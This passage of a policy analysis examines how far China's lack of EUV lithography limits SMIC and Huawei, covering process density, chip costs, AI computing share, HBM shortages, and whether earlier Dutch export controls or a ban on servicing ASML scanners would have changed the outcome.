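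Huawei's own account also supports the view that the lack of EUV still limits China. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, writes that the whole industry is running out of ways to shrink transistors. She adds that the constraint "became binding earlier and bears down more severely" for companies without the best lithography.

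The lack of EUV could limit China in three ways: by restricting how fine a process SMIC can reach, by raising the cost of each working chip, or by reducing the total computing power of the chips China can make. It could be decisive for one of these and nearly irrelevant for another.

### The finest process SMIC can reach

Optics alone do not limit SMIC to 7nm. An immersion scanner can print lines about 76 nm apart, and self-aligned quadruple patterning, which SMIC uses for its finest wires, divides that spacing by four, to about 19 nm. The finest wires in TSMC's 5nm process are 28 nm apart. A single EUV exposure cannot go much below 26 nm, so an immersion scanner with quadruple patterning can produce more closely spaced lines when the pattern is plain and parallel.

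Cutting those lines into separate wires is the difficult part. An immersion scanner cannot print two cuts with one mask if they are much closer together than 76 nm. Where cuts are close together on lines 28 nm apart, the fab needs at least three masks, and at 19 nm it needs four. At 19 nm the cuts must also land within about 5 nm of their targets. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that the industry generally considers quadruple patterning the economic limit for deep ultraviolet scanners. SMIC's N+3 process already uses quadruple patterning for the finest wires and the fins that form the transistors.

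Ahmad and Wagner have worked out what SMIC could do next. A hypothetical N+4 would shrink the rows of circuits from 228 to 198 nm and the gate spacing from 57 to 54 nm. The wires connecting neighbouring circuits would then have to be about 35 nm apart instead of 40, so a second wiring layer, and perhaps a third, would need quadruple patterning. A hypothetical N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer to make room at the front.

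| Process | Million transistors per square millimetre | Comparable process | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | TSMC N6 | In phones since November 2025 |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | TSMC N5, Samsung SF4 | Projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Intel 18A, high-performance version | Projection |
| Intel 18A, densest version | about 184 | | Available now |

SMIC can therefore probably make 5nm-class chips without EUV, and the claim that EUV is indispensable below 7nm is too strong. Even Frank Rohmund, chief executive of Zeiss, concedes that some 5nm-class designs are possible, according to Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*. Zeiss makes the optics for EUV machines, so he has no reason to play down their importance. He argues instead that such chips could not compete commercially. Stokel-Walker (2026) likewise reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV,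 but the bill keeps growing* that experts doubt further steps would be economically viable.

Shilov (2026) reports in *China crafts working 3nm gate-all-around transistors without EUV* that Chinese researchers have also made working 3nm-type transistors, in which the gate wraps around a stack of thin silicon sheets, without EUV. A laboratory can build a few of these slowly and discard the failures, but a foundry has to make billions on every chip and connect them with wires at a matching density. Shilov expects a full 3nm process to take years.

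SMIC's N+2 process reached phones in August 2023, about five years after TSMC's first 7nm chips, and N+3 followed 27 months later. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer than that, which puts it in 2028 at the earliest. It would then match the density of a process TSMC was selling in 2020, so SMIC's lag would have grown from about five years to more than seven. The EUV argument predicts this, but the estimate is rough and depends on a projection for a process SMIC has not announced.

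### SMIC next to TSMC and Samsung in late 2026

TSMC and Samsung started volume production of 2nm-class chips in late 2025. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Apple and Qualcomm use TSMC's 4nm and 3nm processes, and AMD's MI450X, an AI chip for 2026, combines 2nm and 3nm dies made by TSMC. SMIC's best process matches TSMC's N6, three full generations behind 2nm. SMIC's N+4 might one day equal Samsung's SF4, but SF4 is already two generations old.

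The finished products show a similar gap. The fastest core in Apple's M5 does 2.7 times as much integer work as the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030. Part of the difference comes from Apple's better design, but the M5's newer process also fits more transistors in the same area and lets them run at lower voltage.

Huawei has responded to the lack of EUV by stacking dies. The investment research firm Bernstein thinks this has cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report on the first images of the Kirin 9050 Pro's dies. If Bernstein is right, Huawei has narrowed the gap in products without narrowing the gap in manufacturing processes. But the 9050 Pro's two dies measure about 121 square millimetres each, so each phone needs around 70 per cent more silicon than one with the Kirin 9030.

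Stacking avoids the lithography problem because the connections between dies are much larger than the features a scanner prints. According to He Tingbo, the connections are spaced 1,500 nm apart and have an alignment tolerance of 500 nm, about 300 times looser than the overlay of the NXT:1980Di scanner.

Stacking also makes density figures confusing. Fortune (2026) contrasted Huawei's plans for 1.4nm chips with the industry view that mass production at 5nm and beyond requires EUV. But Huawei is promising only the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031, and it counts the transistors in every stacked layer. Ahmad and Wagner used the same method for AMD's MI450X and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre this year, compared with 295 million on Huawei's roadmap for 2031.

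Huawei's numbers are high even for a single layer. He Tingbo's formula divides two transistors by the gate spacing times the row height:

2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) = 154 million per square millimetre

This is almost exactly the 155 million Huawei reports for the Kirin 9030 Pro and explains why Ahmad and Wagner's figure for the same process is only 113 million. Huawei calculates its figure as if transistors filled every available position, whereas Ahmad and Wagner measured the area that real circuits take up. TSMC's N6 would be at 146 million by Huawei's method.

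### The cost of a working chip

According to reported figures, a working 7nm-class chip costs SMIC about twice as much to make as it costs TSMC. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from the lack of EUV. In a 2023 SemiWiki article, the lithography specialist Fred Chen argued that two immersion exposures, each followed by etching, are much cheaper than one EUV exposure and use half the energy. He added that even four use slightly less energy than one EUV exposure.

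Chen compares the cost of making a pattern. If he is right, SMIC's disadvantage at 7nm comes mostly from ruined chips, lost time and inexperience. For example, if multi-patterning added 30 steps and each ruined 1 per cent of large AI chips, the fab would lose about 26 per cent of them (1 − 0.99^30), however little the extra patterning cost.

Making chips without EUV also takes longer. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. This slows SMIC's learning, because its engineers must wait longer to find out whether a change has improved the finished chips. However, the eight months may include time spent waiting for memory or packaging, so multi-patterning may not explain the whole delay.

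This probably won't stop China as long as the state covers the losses. In an older report on Chinese fabs, SemiAnalysis judged that the advanced ones would fail without subsidies, but that the subsidies were tiny next to what China has spent on electric cars, steel and solar panels. The AI Track puts Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026 at $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, so customers are paying despite the costs.

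Chinese companies still buy from Nvidia when they can. The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market at 34 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Huawei's at 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC had put Nvidia's share at 55 per cent for 2025. Huawei is gaining quickly at home, but American rules have partly closed the market to Nvidia, so Huawei's larger share is weak evidence that its chips are good value. The lack of EUV makes Chinese chips expensive, which is a weak limit on a government willing to pay.

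### China's share of AI computing power

The American Enterprise Institute states that China produces only 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. The institute took this figure from a February 2026 column by Jared Cohen in Time magazine and does not define "capacity".

More recently, the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of that work, puts the ratio at roughly 25 to 1.

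The estimates are closer than they look, because Nvidia is only part of the US-led industry. If Nvidia supplied 60 per cent of that industry's AI computing power, a figure chosen for illustration, Huawei's 4 per cent of Nvidia would be 2.4 per cent of the industry's total. Including other Chinese designers would raise China's share. Huawei shipped 812,000 of the 1.65 million AI cards that Chinese vendors sold at home in 2025, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. If the other vendors' cards were as powerful as Huawei's and also came from Chinese fabs, both generous assumptions, China's computing power would be just under 5 per cent of the US-led industry's.

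The Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would fall further behind even with far more chips:

| Year | Huawei AI chips assumed | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

The council called these volumes very aggressive. Huawei reached the first of them, though mostly with dies from TSMC. Its 2026 target is only enough dies for about 800,000 chips, which would be 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's output at the council's ratio.

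For Huawei's share to fall from 5 to 2 per cent while its volume rises fivefold, Nvidia's total output has to grow at least twelvefold in two years, and more if Huawei's chips improve. That is a steep assumption, but Nvidia can both sell more chips and make each one better. It claims that its new Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous one. Part of such gains comes from TSMC's newer processes, which depend on EUV, so the embargo holds down Huawei's share even in years when something other than lithography limits the number of chips.

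Huawei tries to compensate by joining many weaker chips into large clusters. According to 吕, Huawei had to do this once it accepted that it could not catch up on individual chips. The main technical problem is that chips waste time waiting for data from each other. He Tingbo writes that Huawei's interconnect, Unified Bus, cuts the time to reach memory in another machine from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds.

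That makes a cluster more useful without adding to the total. If a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an American one, a Chinese cluster needs at least three times as many chips to match an American one, along with the wafers, memory and electricity for them. Even 4 per cent of Nvidia's output is a great deal of computing power in one place, so clusters are a good reason to think China can train a large model on its own chips. They help less with serving models to hundreds of millions of users while also running experiments at many companies, and Fedasiuk and Torres think the shortage hurts China there.

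China can also import chips, so its supply is not limited to what it produces. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including their Nvidia and AMD chips, and that this share had been falling.

### A Chinese EUV machine

All these comparisons assume that China has no EUV machine it can use for production. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

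Generating the light is an early step. The machine also needs extremely accurate mirrors, a stage that positions wafers to within about a nanometre, and enough reliability to run all day. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but chips made with its EUV machines went on sale only in 2019. A Chinese team may be much faster because it can copy solutions that ASML had to invent. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* reports that ASML's chief executive put China ten to fifteen years behind, though he made that estimate before China's prototype became public. Even on the government's schedule, the machine would not affect the chips China makes this year or next. It could end the embargo's usefulness around 2030, well before Chinese fabs have matched ASML's volume.

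In June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly concerned that EUV technology had already reached China. ASML categorically denied shipping any EUV system there, or any component designed specifically for one (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). Industry observers were sceptical of Lutnick's concern, and some ridiculed it. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs ASML's specialists to install and maintain it.

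The chips that have appeared since then do not support the allegation. Huawei's new phone processor reportedly combines N+3 and N+2 dies. A single EUV exposure could print N+3's finest wires, which are 32.5 nm apart, so a foundry with a production EUV machine would have little reason to make them by quadruple patterning. This does not rule out a machine in a laboratory, which would not show up in products. Lutnick and ASML could also both be right, if parts of older machines reached China through the second-hand market. Reuters had reported that the Shenzhen team used such parts. These parts would help Chinese engineers build their own machine but would not give SMIC a working one.

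### Whether memory is the tighter limit

Running a large model requires constantly fetching its parameters from memory, so designers put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor die in an AI chip. HBM consists of stacked memory dies with very fast connections. Without enough of it, Huawei cannot make more of its usual AI chips, even if it has more processor dies.

In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would have 45,000 wafer starts a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. It assumed that at most 20,000 of them would go to Ascend. At 66 large dies per wafer, those would produce 3.2 million good dies a year with a 20 per cent yield, or 7.9 million with a 50 per cent yield. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million. Either SMIC gives Ascend far fewer wafers or something else is limiting production, and SemiAnalysis pointed to HBM. Epoch AI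 agrees that HBM is the binding constraint in the near term. Its estimate of less than 4 per cent already includes stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower substitutes.

This autumn, however, Huawei's executives blamed a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity. Richard Yu said that phone and AI chips compete for it, which a memory shortage alone can't easily explain because phones don't use HBM. The two explanations may apply to different products. An AI chip that uses slower memory avoids the HBM shortage but competes with phone chips for SMIC's wafers. "Capacity" could also include packaging (joining dies and memory into one unit), which the American Enterprise Institute lists as one of China's three bottlenecks, along with logic and memory.

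Packaging matters more as Huawei stacks more dies. He Tingbo reports a yield of almost 100 per cent for the bonding, with spare connections to replace faulty ones. An observer quoted by IT之家 suspects that the yield of the complete package is still low, since Huawei puts the Kirin 9050 Pro only in its most expensive Mate 90 phones. But Huawei may have had commercial reasons to reserve its best processor for those phones, and neither source has published a count of finished chips.

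A shortage of etching, deposition and inspection tools is harder to separate from the lack of EUV, because chipmakers need more of these tools without EUV. The EUV embargo therefore made the American controls on these tools more effective.

Epoch AI identifies software as a second bottleneck after manufacturing. Nvidia's programming tools are mature, while those for Chinese chips have more bugs and poorer documentation. Better scanners would not fix these problems, which give Chinese developers another reason to prefer Nvidia.

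If HBM is the tightest limit on China's AI chip output, critics of the Dutch rules can't assume that another immersion scanner at SMIC means more AI chips this year. Supporters of the EUV embargo can't cite China's small output as proof that the embargo worked, since Huawei might have made far more chips with its existing logic capacity and enough memory. They can still credit the embargo for much of the gap in performance per chip.

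The HBM shortage may end, which would strengthen the critics' case because some of China's immersion scanners went to memory makers. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from CXMT in some of Huawei's Mate 80 phones, with a density roughly one generation behind a Samsung product that has shipped in volume since 2022. CXMT would still have to master stacking and testing to supply HBM in quantity. If it does, scanners that did little for Huawei's AI chips in 2025 could help produce both the memory and the processor dies that had gone unused without it.

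## Whether earlier or wider Dutch controls would have changed the outcome

The fifth premise of the "too late" argument is that an earlier or wider Dutch rule would have prevented China's output of advanced chips. Three imagined cases give a rough idea of how much such a rule could have done:

- **Case A:** the Dutch order of September 2023 takes effect in October 2022, with the same wording.
- **Case B:** the order takes effect on its real date but also covers the NXT:1980i, for every buyer in China.
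- **Case C:** the Netherlands stops all immersion scanners in mid-2019, when it stopped EUV.

The estimates below use the earlier purchase figures and assume that one scanner supports 1,300 to 2,500 7nm-class wafer starts a month. They also assume that a quarter of the withheld machines would have gone to advanced logic lines. That share is probably too high, since SMIC needs only 28 to 54 scanners to reach its target of 70,000 wafer starts a month, and China bought about 250 in four years. All the figures are upper estimates because they assume that the minister refuses every licence and the buyers find no other machine.

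| Case | Scanners withheld | 7nm-class wafer starts lost per month | First 7nm-class chip, July 2022 | Progress beyond 7nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 to 30 | 8,000 to 20,000 | No effect | Lower yield, perhaps a delay |
| B | 60 to 70 | 20,000 to 45,000 | No effect | Fewer wafers, probably no delay |
| C | 275 to 300 | 90,000 to 190,000 | Possibly later | Much harder in any quantity |

### Case A: the same rule in October 2022

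The first 7nm-class chip was already on sale by October 2022, and the rule would have blocked only 25 to 30 scanners, all newer models. If the Dutch had also allowed four months of licensed shipments, as they actually did, ASML could have delivered until the end of January 2023, and the number would have fallen to about 23.

The government expected the order to have a narrow reach. The explanatory notes in the Staatscourant forecast 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. ASML expected the US and Dutch rules together to reduce its potential 2024 sales in China by 10 to 15% (Sterling, 2024, *ASML expects US, Dutch export rules to hit China sales by 10-15%*). That share of its 2023 sales in China, which were €6.4 billion, would be €640 to €960 million, or about 9 to 18 immersion scanners at the American Enterprise Institute's prices.

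In reality, fabs more than made up for this loss by switching to the NXT:1980i. In 2023 the switch might have taken longer, since ASML seems to have had a long queue of orders, but the lasting difference would have been in accuracy. Case A would have somewhat reduced SMIC's yield or delayed its N+3 process if SMIC developed that process on newer scanners bought in 2023, but would have changed almost nothing if it used older ones.

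### Case B: the NXT:1980i included from the start

Chinese fabs bought roughly 70 NXT:1980i machines between September 2023 and September 2024, when the Netherlands actually extended licensing to that model. In case B, they would have received about 60 fewer if ASML had been free to ship the machines until the end of 2023, as it was with the newer models. The Mate 60 Pro was already on sale by September 2023, so its first processors would have been unaffected.

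Most of the effect depends on how the government would have decided licence applications. If it had approved them as freely as it seems to have done since September 2024, the controls in case B would have withheld almost no scanners. If it had refused every application until the end of 2025, they would have withheld a total of 170 to 190.

A lenient Dutch minister could even have weakened the controls on advanced fabs. From November 2023 the United States blocked exports of the NXT:1980i to what ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "a handful of fabs". When the Dutch extended their own rule in 2024, ASML had to apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export the machine to these fabs. In case B, The Hague would probably have taken over this licensing a year earlier.

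A country-wide refusal also stops companies that buy in place of a listed one. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that some companies bought from the American toolmaker Lam Research in this way. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already under restrictions fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that Washington later restricted rose by about $2 billion.

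Refusals in 2023 and 2024 would have taken time to affect output. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had bought. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, infers that many tools were still waiting to be installed. Case B would first have shrunk this reserve, and would have reduced output only when SMIC needed the reserve to expand, in 2025 and 2026. SMIC's reported plan to double its 7nm-class capacity needs 14 to 27 more scanners, and a quarter of the scanners withheld in case B is 15 to 18. Strict refusals could therefore have prevented much of this year's growth, unless SMIC took scanners from its older lines.

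N+3 would probably have appeared anyway, because a foundry can develop a process on a few machines. But in November 2023 Fuller expected strict licensing, together with wear on machines ASML could no longer service, to eventually push SMIC back from 7nm to 14nm. He also predicted a compromise in which ASML would ship the NXT:1980i with software that kept it from reaching the overlay needed for 7nm. Neither forecast has been properly tested, because the strict licensing he had in mind did not follow.

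### Case C: no immersion scanners after 2019

Case C would have withheld the about 250 scanners that Chinese fabs bought from 2022 to 2025, plus those they bought in the two and a half years before. The fabs bought 21 in 2022, so our guess is that they bought 10 to 20 a year in the earlier period, which would bring the total to 275 to 300.

SMIC could still have used older machines. Rhodium Group dates the NXT:1970Ci to 2013 and the NXT:1980Di to 2015, so both had been on the market for years. One or two scanners are enough to develop a process and print a modest number of bitcoin-mining chips. Even case C might therefore have only delayed the July 2022 chip.

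The effect on volume would have been much larger. Chinese fabs would have had to make phone processors, AI chips, memory and a growing number of older chips with the scanners they owned in 2019. The state could have reserved the 14 to 27 scanners needed for 35,000 advanced wafer starts a month, but only by making fewer other chips. N+3 and Huawei's stacked processors, which need more scanner time per phone, would have made that choice harder.

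In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended something close to case C. Its final report, quoted in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, called for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to presume denial of export licenses for both EUV and immersion scanners. The commission expected Chinese fabs to have trouble repairing or replacing their machines, which would slow production of 7nm and 5nm chips "at scale", but it did not predict that China would make none.

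At the American Enterprise Institute's prices, 275 to 300 scanners are worth $15 to $23 billion. ASML might have made up much of that with sales elsewhere. Its former chief executive Peter Wennink said that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", perhaps after "a temporary hiccup". The Netherlands would also have needed exceptions for foreign-owned plants in China, like those the United States granted to Taiwanese and South Korean companies soon after its own October 2022 rule.

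### Nikon, and scanners already in China

If the Dutch had acted alone, Chinese fabs could have turned to Nikon for immersion scanners. Three years before the hypothetical ban in case C, Nikon announced a scanner developed for 7nm mass production with multi-patterning (Nikon, 2016).

Nikon makes few of these machines, however. Van Gerven (2025, *Nikon aims to challenge ASML’s dominance in ArF immersion*) reports that Nikon sold 11 in the year to March 2024. If it had sold that many every year from mid-2019 to the end of 2025, all to China, it would have supplied about 70, a quarter of the number withheld in case C. A captive Chinese market would have given Nikon a reason to expand, but new models take years to develop. Nikon plans to deliver a prototype of its next platform by 2027.

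Chinese fabs also seem to have had little interest in Nikon while they could buy from ASML. In February 2024 Nikon launched an immersion scanner for the same kind of "middle critical" layers as recent versions of the NXT:1980i. It sold no immersion scanners from April to December, while Chinese fabs were buying record numbers from ASML. Japan's export controls may explain part of this. Another reason is that Nikon scanners have trouble aligning to layers printed on ASML machines, a problem that van Gerven (2026), in *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business*, describes as hard to solve. Fabs without access to ASML would have been more willing to buy from Nikon, and could have avoided the alignment problem by equipping whole new lines with Nikon machines.

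The other way to get around a ban was to use scanners bought for older chips. The Dutch government (2023) played down this risk, telling parliament in April 2023 that a buyer cannot simply install such a machine somewhere else, because the site has to meet technical requirements and staff from the Netherlands, who need export licences for the work, always help to set it up. But the Foundation for American Innovation (2025), a think tank, told Congress that Chinese companies stockpile NXT:1980i machines bought for older chips or divert them to advanced lines.

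The minister's argument applies best to a scanner that someone wants to move between plants. But a fab can also leave the scanner where it is and use it to print more advanced chips. Converting production lines this way would have weakened the effect of the controls in all three cases, though it would also have reduced the output of older chips.

### American licences for SMIC

SMIC also needed etching, deposition and inspection tools, most of them American or Japanese. When the United States put the company on its export list in December 2020, it applied a presumption of denial only to licence applications for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10nm and below. Many tools work for several generations of chips and so did not meet that test.

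The House committee obtained two toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The first company filed 196 between January 2021 and December 2024. Washington approved 110, denied 22, returned 32 without action and had not decided the other 32. The second company filed 66, of which Washington approved 39 and denied 5. Counting only approvals and denials, Washington approved 83 per cent of the first company's applications and 89 per cent of the second's.

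The committee thinks the approved equipment was very likely not advanced, though its data do not identify the items. This is only partly reassuring, because Fuller reports that SMIC ordered advanced tools in the name of its older fabs.

Licences from 2021 and early 2022 fit the timing of the Mate 60 Pro better than the later ones that Fuller blames, but the committee does not break down its figures by year.

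Washington was capable of being stricter. According to Fuller, it was much tougher on the memory maker YMTC, probably because it put the company on the export list in December 2022. CSIS reports that earlier American controls reversed some of China's progress in flash memory, which YMTC makes.

If the United States had treated SMIC the same way from 2020, it might have been able to limit 7nm production without Dutch help. Inspection tools would have been the best place to start, because Chinese suppliers had made very little progress on them and a fab without good ones loses yield. Etching equipment would have been harder to block. In 2021 YMTC bought about 57 per cent of its etching equipment from two American companies, but 18 per cent came from Tokyo Electron, which could have tried to sell more. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American equipment on its own,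 but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

The Dutch government still bears responsibility, even though the United States also granted licences. An advanced chip line needs both scanners and etching tools, so a government that reliably withheld either could have stopped it from growing. The Dutch were in the better position to do so, because ASML had only one small competitor for immersion scanners.

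### Whether a ban would have sped up Chinese toolmaking

An earlier ban might also have pushed China to develop its own machines sooner. CSIS, however, argues against a simple link between controls and progress. It finds that China advanced most in sectors without controls, mainly citing electric cars, solar cells and the equipment to make solar cells. For the chip industry, it cites a review by the research firm Bernstein of the targets China set in 2015. Bernstein expected China to beat its targets for designing and manufacturing chips but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials.

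China was planning to build its own advanced lithography machines before the controls began. Its 2015 plan called for an immersion scanner before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030. CSIS found that research spending at eight large Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly since 2021.

Comparing China's progress in chip equipment with its progress in solar cannot show the effect of export controls, because governments tend to restrict the machines that are hardest to copy, where China would have progressed slowly anyway. CSIS itself attributes most of the difference to the greater complexity of chip equipment, and warns against confident claims about what would have happened under other rules.

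Some of its evidence even suggests the opposite. In 2019 YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to replacing American technology because they feared future controls, although no significant American control applied to the company yet. A ban on all immersion scanners that year would have given every Chinese fab the same fear.

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* cites another CSIS study, from November 2024, which concluded that American controls risk "accelerating China's relative technological gains". Fuller's figures for simpler equipment are consistent with this, with Chinese suppliers' share of deposition purchases by domestic foundries rising from 8.5 per cent in 2020 to 25 per cent in the first ten months of 2022. The pressure to buy Chinese equipment has since become official policy. TrendForce (2026) reports that chipmakers must now source more than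 half the equipment for new production domestically.

Scanners are much harder to replace than deposition tools, and in 2025 China still had no commercially viable immersion machine. A ban in 2019 would have given Chinese fabs a stronger reason to test domestic prototypes, which might have produced a usable machine a few years earlier. Chinese companies probably could not have built close to 300 by 2025.

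### How quickly The Hague could have acted

The Dutch needed only to withhold a licence to stop EUV exports to China in 2019, because EUV machines were already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the Netherlands and other countries coordinate export controls. Immersion scanners were not on the list, so restricting them would have required a new Dutch rule. Adding them to the list requires every member to agree. In a letter to parliament on 8 March, the Dutch government (2023) said agreement was unlikely because Russia, a member, could block the proposal.

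The Netherlands could also act alone, because EU law allows a member state to control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. The June 2023 order relies on that power. The EU regulation in force in 2019 had a similar clause, so case C was legally possible, though American officials were not asking for it then.

Dutch MPs asked about American requests on immersion scanners, the earliest of which dates from 1 June 2022. Bloomberg had reported that the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, was seeking a ban on older deep ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government (2022) would not say what he had discussed with the trade minister, but acknowledged that it considers economic interests in such decisions.

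The Dutch government announced the actual order on 8 March 2023, and it took effect on 1 September, just under six months later. At that pace, a rule announced on the day of the reported request would have taken effect in late November 2022. Case A is therefore slightly faster than the Dutch could have managed even if they had agreed at once. If they had announced the order on 7 October 2022, the day of the American rule, it would have taken effect in early April 2023, five months earlier than it did, and covered perhaps ten more of the newer scanners.

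On 20 December 2022, the Dutch government (2022) told parliament that it had no change of policy to report and would make its own assessment. The cabinet had already adopted a framework for chip technology exports in December 2020, according to a government letter from earlier in December 2022 (Dutch government, 2022). The framework aimed to prevent military and other unwanted uses, avoid strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

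In its March 2023 letter, the government explained its slow and narrow approach. It said that companies needed time to adapt, that it wanted support from other EU states, and that it had chosen the equipment with "surgical" precision to avoid disrupting supply chains and keep competition fair.

A Dutch rule without a Japanese one would have been unfair to ASML, which would have lost sales while Nikon and Tokyo Electron remained free to supply the same fabs. By CSIS's count, Dutch and Japanese companies together made more than 99 per cent of the world's lithography scanners and similar machines in 2019. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, less than six weeks before the Dutch order, so waiting for Japan explains much of the delay in controlling the newer scanners.

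It does not explain the extra year on the NXT:1980i. In April 2023 the Dutch trade minister told parliament that the cabinet would consider further measures if exports of more common technology proved to harm security. The Mate 60 Pro appeared four months later, and in October the United States published an overlay limit that covered the machine. Case B required only a limit of 2.40 nm instead of 1.50 nm, which needed no new legal power.

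## Whether the scanners already in China can still be constrained

Governments cannot take back the scanners that China bought under the earlier rules, but they can still make them less useful by stopping ASML from maintaining them. They can also stop further sales.

Stopping sales now would still have some effect. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy CTS that Chinese plants hold 343 ASML immersion scanners. They have recently bought 80 to 90 a year, which adds about a quarter to that fleet annually. SMIC needs 14 to 27 scanners to double its 7nm-class capacity and may already have some of them in storage. Any growth beyond that would require new machines or scanners from its older lines.

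A ban on servicing would go further, because it would affect every scanner China has bought since the first one.

### What keeps a scanner running

An immersion scanner stays accurate to a nanometre or two only if engineers keep servicing it. The chamber that produces the laser's light wears out, and the parts that hold the water under the lens get dirty and damaged. Sensors and wafer stages drift, so engineers must measure the error and recalibrate the machine, partly with software that only ASML has.

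Few companies make the scanners' parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in California, and Zeiss makes the lenses in Germany. The American Enterprise Institute says that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months and that ASML often does this work on site in China.

Chinese engineers can already do some of this work themselves. The Financial Times report on upgraded scanners described new stages and sensors, which are difficult to fit. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted software that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning, but the institute says Chinese engineers have reportedly kept developing their own tools.

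Neither the Dutch nor the American government has cut off servicing altogether. American citizens need a US licence to service machines at advanced Chinese fabs. Staff from the Netherlands need a Dutch export licence to help set up a machine, so the Dutch government also has at least some legal control. In April 2026 the institute was still urging both governments to restrict servicing.

### How fast output would fall

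Estimates of the effect are rare and vague. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an American advocacy group, says that tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing fleet obsolete "within a few years", but gives no calculation. Faisal writes that the fabs could stop operating, without saying when. Fuller forecast that worn machines would help push SMIC back to 14nm, but also gave no date.

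If ASML stopped servicing the scanners in China, slower repairs would probably reduce output before any machine failed for good. ASML puts its scanners' uptime above 97 per cent. If the other 3 per cent consists of one-day repairs, each machine stops about once a month. If each repair took ten days without ASML, uptime would fall to about 76 per cent and the fleet would lose about a fifth of its output.

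Permanent failures would add to this. Nobody has published a failure rate for immersion scanners running without ASML's support, so the table uses three assumed rates. The last column assumes that SMIC needs 54 scanners, the higher estimate, to reach its target of 70,000 advanced wafer starts a month.

| Share of scanners lost each year | Left after three years, out of 343 | Years until only 54 are left |
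|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 18 |
| 30% | 118 | 5 |
| 50% | 43 | 3 |

If the Chinese government prioritized advanced chips over everything else, a servicing ban would stop their production within a few years only at the fastest of these rates. At the slowest, it would hurt makers of older chips and memory long before it forced SMIC to cut its 7nm-class output.

But the table lists each scanner as either working or broken, and accuracy can decline long before a machine stops. An NXT:1980i whose overlay error has grown from 1.6 to 3 nm can still print many older chips. At 7nm it would ruin more chips, or need so many repeated exposures that production slowed. A fab can respond by using its most accurate scanners for the critical layers, as long as it has enough accurate ones.

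Most likely, therefore, output would fall moderately in the first year and yields would then decline, more for 7nm-class chips than for older ones. Any estimate of how quickly yields would decline is a guess, and the rate depends heavily on how well Chinese engineers can calibrate the machines.

### Stocks of parts and spare machines

Chinese fabs have had years to prepare for a servicing ban, and the spare-parts purchases Fuller reported in 2023 suggest that SMIC began early.

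In September 2026, Chinese chipmakers were reported to hold a three-year buffer of equipment or parts. A three-year buffer of whole immersion scanners is implausible. At 80 to 90 purchases a year, it would be 240 to 270 scanners, which is most of the fleet, and SMIC could hardly have expanded as it has if most of China's machines were in storage. A three-year stock of some parts is more plausible, but it would have to include the parts the scanners turn out to need.

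Unused scanners are a poor substitute for a stock of parts. If Chinese fabs took apart 30 of their 343 machines to keep the other 313 running, the 30 spares of a part that wears out once a year on each scanner would last about five weeks. Spares of a part that fails once in ten years would last almost a year. Dismantling machines therefore helps most with parts that rarely break, and the fabs would soon need another supplier for parts that wear out regularly.

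### What the MATCH Act would do

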